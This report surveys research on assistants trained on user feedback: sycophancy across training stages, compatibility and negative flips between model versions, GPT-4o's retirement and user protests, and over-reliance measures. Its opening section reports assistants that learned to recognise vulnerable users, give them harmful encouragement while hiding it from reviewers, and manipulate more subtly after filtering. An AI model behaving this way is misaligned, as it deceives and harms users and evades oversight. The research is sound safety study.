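- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

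The booking conversations are the clearest case of approval replacing correctness, because a booking either exists or does not, and the user rates the reply before finding out. Ratings in the therapy conversations depend more on who is giving them. Many real people would rate a therapist higher for telling them a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

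An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are easily influenced. If the assistant is frank with everyone, 30% of those 20 and 80% of the others approve, which makes 6 + 784 = 790 approvals. If it gives everyone harmful encouragement, 90% of the 20 but only 10% of the others approve, which makes 18 + 98 = 116. If it encourages the 20 and is frank with the rest, it gets 18 + 784 = 802 approvals, 12 more than by being frank with everyone. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with harmful encouragement.

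Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the assistant to manipulate users more subtly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers let the models reason privately, the reasoning tended to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

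The experiments show what training on this kind of feedback can produce, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. The researchers wrote the rewards for harmful advice into the simulation and acknowledge that the conversations about trying something harmful are unrealistic. The background descriptions of the vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which may have made them easier to recognise than real people. However, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations might pick up similar cues.

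### Which stage of training makes assistants sycophantic?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training that rewards approval. Several studies from 2026 tested this explanation on open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection and becomes a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers they can verify.

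*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to follow three families of models through these stages. The pushback test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user argued against it. The opinion test measured how often a model sided with the user's stated views. The social test measured how a model responded to requests for personal advice and similar messages, for instance whether it validated the user or accepted a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

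| Test and model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
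| Social, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose 11.7 points during the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

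The 92% figure describes how much of the final sycophancy score was present before preference training, not how much each stage added. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, which rose from 72.1 in the base model to 84.8 after fine-tuning and 92.0 after preference training. Preference training supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, or 36%. A model that agreed with users half the time would score 50 on this test without favouring them. Counting only points above 50, the fine-tuned model already had 83% of the final total. Yang and colleagues' main conclusion still holds because preference training changed little in most of the other comparisons, but its contribution here was substantial.

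They also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training datasets evoked it. The average was similar for fine-tuning and preference data, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning. Even so, the preferred answers evoked the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three families. The preference data thus slightly favoured sycophancy, although the models did not always become more sycophantic.

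### Why the tracing studies disagree

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviours. A model may defer to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it may give up its answer when the user objects. The team tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions.

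They separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a claim moves it. If p is the probability that the model gives to an option, then

gap = log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 1.1 in log probability. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. After further training, it gives its own answer 95% and the suggested one 1%, a gap of 4.6, and even a push of 3 doesn't change its answer. The trained model changes its answer less often, although the user's claim influences it twice as much. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the stages after pretraining made the typical lead over the next-best answer about 2 to 20 times as large.

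Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim generally influenced it more than an unreliable stranger's. But the base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while models that had been through fine-tuning or later stages gave up correct answers more often. Preference training had no consistent effect. It made Tülu 3 less likely to give way, as Yang and colleagues also found, but made OLMo 2 more likely to.

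The wording of the objection also matters. Both teams tested Tülu 3, which is built on the base model Llama 3.1. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, it abandoned at most about 20% of its correct answers after the bare objection, but about half when the user named a different answer. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, it abandoned 59%. Their simulated users argued harder, moving from simple disagreement to appeals to authority, reasons and citations. Calling the model resistant or sycophantic would be misleading without describing the pressure it was under.

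*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 copies of models from 30 lines of development. Each model received a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already stated. The user then either disagreed or, as a control, made a neutral remark. At one point in its pretraining, OLMo 3 abandoned the verdict 46% of the time even after the neutral remark.

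Most of the models gave way to users before fine-tuning began. In OLMo 3, the extra rate of giving way under pressure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding data that included instructions. In Apertus, this rate stayed low until fine-tuning. Across 29 lines of development, the rate typically changed by 0.11 between the base model and the final one, rising in some and falling in others.

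Preference training mattered more for *which* questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai predicted these questions for the final version of Tülu 3, and knowing how the model behaved after its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. Knowing how a model trained differently from the same base behaved removed only 19%. Two models with the same average score can therefore fail on different questions, and a developer who checks only the average after a round of preference training could miss the change.

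Some research finds that preference training plays a larger role in the overall amount of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues cite work by Blank and others in which models became more likely to give way under pressure mainly during preference training. These studies differ so much in their models, questions and forms of pressure that the results do not point to a single stage of training as the source of all sycophancy.

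### Do these findings clear users' ratings?

Yang and colleagues studied preference training on fixed, published sets of answer pairs, whereas OpenAI's additional reward came from thumbs ratings by people using ChatGPT. The tracing studies did not test that kind of reward, so they neither confirm nor rule out OpenAI's suspicion. OpenAI was also explaining a change between two versions of an assistant that had already been through the usual stages of training, and an update can make an already sycophantic assistant more sycophantic.

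People's approval may also have influenced the open models earlier than it seems, through the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues point out that leading commercial models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote a sizeable part of those examples. If the commercial models had learned to please people, the open models could have picked up the habit by imitating them. As a first check, Yang and colleagues measured one collection of human preferences and found that it evoked the sycophantic pattern less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did. This does not settle the matter, because they measured only one collection and could not examine the commercial models' training.

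Who supplies the preferences also makes a difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared the votes of real users on Chatbot Arena with the choices of crowdworkers in Anthropic's data. When the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the tendency to prefer the more agreeable answer grew from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points among the Chatbot Arena voters, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with users could therefore collect preferences that favor agreement more strongly on high-stakes questions. The Meta researchers still consider human preferences a weaker cause of sycophancy than people often assume. They recommend checking preference data for cases where agreement is inappropriate and rebalancing the data before training.

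They also found that sycophancy can increase without any human ratings. Developers sometimes have a language model grade answers against written criteria instead. The researchers trained a small model this way, using criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the criteria stressed a value and 36.9% of the time when they stressed its opposite.

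Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the trouble with GPT-4o, as OpenAI suspected. But the profiles described invented people, and the experiment did not include the April update.

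Meta's heart experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of live reactions, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Testing those versions for sycophancy and factual accuracy would show whether the reward had made them more agreeable or less correct, but Han and colleagues report neither test.

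## How do model updates affect the trust users have already formed?

Each round of feedback produces a new version of the model, but users' trust is based on the old one. After a year with the fraud score, a caseworker may know that it is usually right about new accounts and often wrong about joint ones. She follows it on new accounts and ignores it on joint accounts, which is appropriate reliance. Suppose retraining then makes the score much better on joint accounts and slightly worse on new ones. The new version is more accurate overall, but her habits lead her to accept its new mistakes and ignore its improved advice on joint accounts.

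Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update fits what users have already learned, which they call compatibility. It is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update can make a model more accurate but make the person and the model perform worse together.

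### How a better model can lead to more mistakes

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which 80. She accepts its advice on those and decides the other 20 herself, correctly, so all 100 decisions are right. An update raises the model's accuracy to 90%, but the new version fails on 8 of the 80 cases the old one got right. It is still right on the other 72, so its compatibility with the old version is 72/80, or 0.90.

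If she keeps her habits, she accepts eight wrong answers and makes 92 right decisions. The new model is also right on 18 of the 20 cases she decides alone, but she already got those right.

| Model and user's habits | Right decisions | Cases she decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, accepts advice where it is reliable | 100 | 20 |
| New model, same habits as before | 92 | 20 |
| New model, accepts all its advice | 90 | 0 |
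| New model, has learned where it now fails | 100 | 10 |

The last row assumes she can decide the eight newly failed cases correctly without advice. The update then helps her by halving the number of cases she has to work out herself. But she first has to find out that the model has changed, and where.

The harm depends on how much the user knew about the old model's errors. Someone who accepted all of the old model's advice would go from 80 right decisions to 90 with the same update. An incompatible update is therefore worst for the users who had learned the most about the system. If the old model's errors had followed no recognisable pattern, nobody could have learned which 80 answers to accept, so the update would not have caused this harm.

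### Training against new errors

Ordinary training treats all errors alike, whether or not the old model made them too. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new ones:

total penalty = error on all cases + λ × error on cases the old model got right

The developers choose λ, the weight on new errors. Suppose they have two candidates for the next version. Candidate P makes 10 errors in 100 cases, 8 of them new, and candidate Q makes 12 errors, 2 of them new. If the penalty is the number of errors plus λ times the number of new errors, it is 10 + 8λ for P and 12 + 2λ for Q, so training favours Q when λ is above one third. Q is less accurate, but its compatibility is 78/80, or 0.975. The experienced user in the example would make 98 right decisions with Q and 92 with P. A newcomer who accepts everything would make 88 with Q and 90 with P.

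In tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, models retrained in the usual way were not compatible with the old ones. The penalty made updates more compatible, and developers could change λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

The penalty requires developers to know which of the old model's answers were right. For the claims tool, they know this only for claims that someone has investigated. A music service has no right answers, so the nearest equivalent would be the share of a listener's liked recommendations that the new version would still make. This is less reliable because a listener may be glad to hear something different.

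Users also rely on a model for different things. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user. In one test, which used family roles such as "wife" and "own child" in place of users, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average. The gain was about 60% for one group and 4% for another.

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several ways to reduce negative flips. Developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one (distillation), combine the predictions of several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case.

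### Correct answers that newer language models lose

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of small open language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the range across the five updates. Compatibility is 100% minus the share of lost answers.

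| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Formerly right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (hard multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |

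Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but on every test, each updated model got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. The largest of these losses need some caution. On GPQA, the old Gemma model answered 127 of 448 questions correctly, or 28%, when guessing would give 25%. Many of those 127 answers were probably lucky guesses, and a new model could easily miss the same questions without being worse at anything.

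On multiple-choice questions, the lost answers tended to be ones the old model had given with lower confidence. A user who could see that confidence would have had some reason not to rely on them. This pattern was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three trials, on HumanEval, this repaired 29.4% of the negative flips, or five of only 17, and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. But the old model also got wrong some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. In another trial these losses cancelled out the repairs, and in the third they outweighed them, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points. The researchers chose the warning signal for each trial after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

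Commercial models show the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human assessors' grades with those from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the prompts stayed the same across versions. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini produced a regression rate of 28.0%. The much smaller step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced a rate of 2.3%.

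Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini got right, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgements, which makes the loss larger. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade about 58% of the time and GPT-5 Mini about 37%, a fall of 21 points. Losing 28% of 58% would explain a fall of at most 16 points. On the all-judgements reading, the update lost nearly half of the older model's right answers, and its compatibility was about 0.52. The same calculation gives about 0.95 for the Gemini update. Some of the Gemini losses may be noise. The researchers ran each Gemini version three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but they don't report how many individual grades changed between identical runs.

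With a more structured prompt, in which the models answered a set of questions about each passage, the same GPT update had a regression rate of only 11.5%, and accuracy rose. Someone who used GPT-5 Mini with that prompt would have correctly judged the update an improvement for their work, while someone who used the simple prompt would have correctly found it much worse for theirs.

Neither study involved users, so they show how many right answers disappear in an update and not how much trust goes with them.

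### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Users' attachment to an old version can also influence updates. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o at the same time. The company's demonstrations had emphasised that GPT-5 was better at programming and made fewer things up. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

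Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o came back as an optional older model for subscribers, while GPT-5 remained the default.

Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that could show more of the behavior people had liked in GPT-4o.

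On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It also said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

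That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not say whether it meant 0.1% of all users or only of those who could. Even 0.1% would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

The retirement went ahead on schedule. On 11 March, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had presented as answers to the complaints, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 in February had to switch again within a month.

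Developers who connect to OpenAI's models through a programming interface kept access to GPT-4o for longer, but not to every version. Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the version that followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest version still available was a fixed copy from November 2024, so developers who had tuned a product to the later behaviour could not get that behaviour back.

### Who protested, and why

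In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the week or so after GPT-5's release. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, about 27% described attachment to it as a companion, and some did both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. A student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

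Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used language about rights, consent or fair procedure, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in the posts that mentioned this loss. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. But nearly all of the difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", and people who write that a company forced something on them are likely to mention their rights too.

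Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. In about 40% of the posts with enough content to analyse, users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and many of these posts included two.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
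| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into these categories, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Both studies chose posts by a campaign's hashtag, which excludes most people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The posts are good evidence of what the campaigners valued, but they don't show how many other users agreed.

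### Were users defending a good model or a flattering one?

The campaign can be seen as a reasonable defence of something useful. GPT-5 could be better on average and still worse at a particular person's daily tasks, as the measurements of negative flips suggest. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction. In one session, GPT-5 made things up twice and responded as if it had read a story that it clearly had not. People had also spent months learning how to phrase requests and which answers to check, and this knowledge suddenly became less useful. OpenAI partly accepted the argument when it said that subscribers needed more time. If someone wants a brainstorming partner with a certain style, the right choice depends mostly on her own taste, and lower error rates elsewhere don't show that she was wrong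 to prefer the old model.

But people may also have grown attached to GPT-4o because it had learned to please them. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to the model for flattery, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's usual style as people-pleasing. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so some users may have mourned a fault that the company had tried to fix. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted flattering models more and called them objective. A user's sincere belief that GPT-4o gave her honest support is therefore weak evidence that it did.

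If the flattery explanation is right, users' approval can protect a flawed model from being replaced. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning to survive. Developers train it to be liked, its users campaign for it, and the company keeps it or makes the next one more like it. After first removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI brought it back and kept it for six months. OpenAI says the complaints also shaped models that everyone used.

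Both explanations can be true of the same person, who might use GPT-4o to edit her stories and to approve of her decisions. She could test whether she still preferred GPT-4o's edits by comparing both models' edits without knowing which was which. A blind comparison would be much less helpful for the decisions, because she might pick the more flattering reply again. Researchers would instead have to follow people after they lost the model, which neither Lai nor Wu did. The case for bringing GPT-4o back is therefore stronger for creative work than for emotional support, even though more people in Lai's sample wrote about companionship.

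Making the model warmer in response to the complaints could reduce its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer made them less accurate, while instructing them to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. A warmth setting that each user can change may therefore be safer than a warmer model for everyone, if developers build the setting with instructions rather than training.

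### Preparing users for a new version

Release notes usually list what has improved. An experienced user also needs to know what has become worse, which an average score doesn't show. In a useful note for the claims tool, developers might write that the new score misses more fraud among recently opened accounts and is now reliable on joint ones. They can find such patterns by listing the negative flips on cases with known outcomes and looking for what they have in common. None of the studies of updates discussed here tested whether such notes help people adjust.

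Advance notice doesn't necessarily prevent protest. GPT-4o disappeared when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, whereas users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement in 2026. Wu found that posting peaked around the 2026 retirement. The comparison is a poor test of the effect of notice, because the second removal looked permanent and the campaigners had already organised. Software studies that Wu reviews recommend marking a feature as outdated before removing it and telling people what to use instead.

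Letting people choose their version gives them time to learn the new one while still using the old one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how organisations can turn on some older models for a limited period. In research that Lai reviews, compulsory interface changes caused stress and hostile comments, while optional ones with clear settings helped people adapt. However, the option has to be easy to find and has to work. One Reddit user was relieved to get the older models back but complained that the option was buried in the settings, and another complained that GPT-5.1 overrode the selection.

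Staying with an old version can also lead to errors. In the study by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, but going back turned 21.8% from right to wrong. (As with the GPT update, the accuracy figures fit only if these are shares of all judgements.) An old version that is cheap or familiar can therefore be less reliable, and a caseworker who stays with last year's score may miss fraud that the new one can detect.

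With a gradual rollout, developers can catch a harmful update before it reaches everyone, if they look at the right users. In the worked example, the update leads an experienced user to make 8 fewer right decisions in every 100, and a newcomer who accepts everything to make 10 more. The average result falls if more than about 56% of users are experienced. The update would therefore do well in an A/B test on a product with many new users, but badly in an office of long-serving caseworkers. Developers could report the two groups separately and run the test long enough for experienced users to learn where the new version fails.

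## How can feedback be used without approval replacing correctness?

When caseworkers accept more of the fraud score's advice after an update, the update may have helped them or misled them. To find out which, developers have to count right and wrong advice separately:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, both before and after the update.

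| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users accept | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong advice that users accept | 5 | 16 |
| All advice that users accept | 65 | 92 |
| Under-reliance | 20/80 = 25% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance | 5/20 = 25% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Correct outcomes, if users always replace rejected advice with the right answer | 95 | 84 |

A team that tracked only acceptance would count the rise from 65 to 92 as an improvement, even though users now end up with 11 fewer correct outcomes.

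The last row applies to a caseworker who fully investigates every claim on which she disagrees with the tool. That takes her 35 investigations before the update and 8 after it. If she had no time to investigate and did the opposite of any yes-or-no advice she rejected, she would make 75 right decisions before the update and 80 after it. Developers therefore need to know what users do when they reject advice, as well as how often they reject it.

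Surveys of trust can't replace these counts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that measuring trust doesn't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-assisted pathology, describes a stricter measure of over-reliance that counts only cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the tool's wrong answer. The measure excludes mistakes people would have made alone, but it requires them to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's advice.

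The advice in the example is 80% accurate throughout, so testing the model without its users would not reveal any problem with the update. Developers need safeguards at several points in a retraining round.

### Asking whether the advice was right and whether it helped

The round begins when caseworkers give feedback on the current version. A thumbs-up may mean that a score was right, useful, or both. For example, a caseworker may find a wrong score useful because the account details beside it led her to a different fraud, or a right one useless because she was already investigating the claim.

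A fraud detection tool can ask users two separate questions, "Is this right?" and "Did this help?", and accept "I don't know yet" as an answer to the first. Developers can then retrain the model only on the answers about correctness and use the answers about helpfulness to improve what the tool displays. Google PAIR recommends telling users how the system will respond to their feedback, which is easier when each question has one purpose.

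The extra question takes time, and people make fewer corrections when correcting is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct mistaken suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that an uncorrected score is right. The question also won't reveal a mistake that the caseworker believes, because she will answer that the score is right.

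*HIVE*, a workshop paper by Son, Choi and colleagues (2025), separates the two judgements in recommenders that explain each recommendation. Suppose a system recommends a video game because it is a cooperative puzzle game. The user says whether that feature truly represents the game, which the paper calls fidelity, and whether she likes the feature, which it calls attunement. The paper calls the combination "veracity". Answers about fidelity change how the system represents the game, and answers about attunement change how it represents the user.

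Both kinds of answer run from 0 to 1. The system compares features in pairs and moves the game closer to the feature with the higher fidelity rating, d₁, and away from the one with the lower rating, d₂. Each pair has a weight of

d₁ × (1 − d₂)

Clear judgements have more effect than doubtful ones, since a pair rated 0.9 and 0.2 has a weight of 0.72, while a pair rated 0.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

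The researchers tested the method on simulated users, based on the records of 20 people on the gaming platform Steam. They counted a game as liked if someone had played it for an unusually long time. In one simulation, they derived the feedback from these records. In the other, a language model generated it. After two rounds of feedback, the share of recommended games that users liked rose from 21% to 50% with feedback from the records, and to 59% with feedback from the language model. An earlier method that uses only likes and dislikes reached 38% and 39%, respectively. The fidelity score, which is 0.5 if explanations can't distinguish true features from false ones and 1 if they do so perfectly, rose from 0.59 to 0.65 and 0.70, respectively.

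The comparison doesn't show how much asking about truth helped by itself, because the earlier method also collected cruder feedback and did not tailor it to each user. The records used in one simulation both supplied the feedback and determined which recommendations counted as successes. Real players would also need to know a game to judge whether the description was true. Son and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to repeat the work with people.

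### Asking again when the outcome is known

If a caseworker doesn't yet know whether a score is right, the tool can ask again when the investigation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this timing matters. They argue that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort their prediction. Their method, hindsight simulation, shows the rater a likely outcome before asking for a rating.

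1. A customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a list of their features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. With immediate feedback, a judge now compares this conversation with another one. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution, and only then does the judge compare the two.
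4. The researchers train the chatbot to produce the kind of conversation that the judge preferred.

During training, language models also played the customers and the judges. The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so it can't earn a better rating by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation contains errors, although the chatbot could still learn something false from those errors.

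With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their decisions fell. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained chatbots. The researchers scored each decision as −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with less for an unnecessarily expensive one.

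| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

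This is strong evidence about a simple task, in which each person had a clear requirement and learned the truth within minutes. It comes from an online experiment with an imaginary shop rather than a live service. People who bought nothing got no new information, so hindsight couldn't show them that they had missed a suitable product. The claims tool's data has the same gap for claims that nobody opens.

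Simulated outcomes would also be risky for the claims tool, because a simulated investigation can find only the kinds of fraud already captured in the simulating model. Waiting for real results is safer but slower. If investigations take four months, every new version is trained on claims at least four months old, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then.

### Sending disputed claims to experts

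Developers next turn the answers into training examples, but some answers will conflict. Two caseworkers may disagree about similar claims, or one may mark a high score as wrong on a claim that an investigation later finds fraudulent. Experienced investigators can settle these cases before the model learns from them.

Experts who review a disputed score should reach their own verdict before they see it, because otherwise they may just confirm it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,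 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

The main drawback is the expert time required. If each round produces 200 disputed claims and each takes half an hour, experts will spend 100 hours on them. They also never see the mistakes that caseworkers accept. In the worked example, users dispute 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations before the update and only 4 after it, so the experts receive fewer mistakes as over-reliance gets worse. Adding a random sample of undisputed claims to their queue would reveal some of the mistakes they now miss.

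The mammogram experiment supports hiding the score from experts, but it used a simulated AI and did not test a review process in a working system.

### Testing against verified answers

After retraining the model, developers need a test that users' opinions can't affect. For this test, they can set aside some fully investigated claims, never train on them, and prevent feedback from changing their recorded outcomes. If many caseworkers wrongly mark honest claims from one region as fraud, the new model may learn their mistake. Its accuracy on the set-aside claims will then fall, if they include enough from that region.

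The set should include randomly chosen claims with low scores, so it also shows how much fraud each version misses. The investigators shouldn't know these claims' scores, for the same reason as the radiologists.

A small test set can miss a real drop in accuracy. For a model that is right 85% of the time, a set of 400 claims has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, while 2,000 claims reduce it to about 1.6. Running the old and new versions on the same claims gives a more precise comparison and shows which claims the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

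Every claim in the set has to be investigated, and the set goes out of date as fraud changes. If developers try 50 versions and keep the one that scores highest, they will partly be choosing the version that was luckiest on these particular claims, so they need to replace some of the claims regularly.

When Meta experimented with heart reactions in a live product, a set of test prompts revealed a slight rise in safety violations that the number of hearts could not have shown. We can't tell from this one example how often such tests stop a harmful release.

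### Deciding what to release

Developers should write the release rule before they see the results, when they have no popular new version to defend. A rule for the claims tool might be:

- On the verified test set, the new version is no more than one percentage point less accurate than the best earlier version.
- In a trial with caseworkers, over-reliance rises by no more than five points.
- If several versions meet both conditions, developers choose among them by approval.

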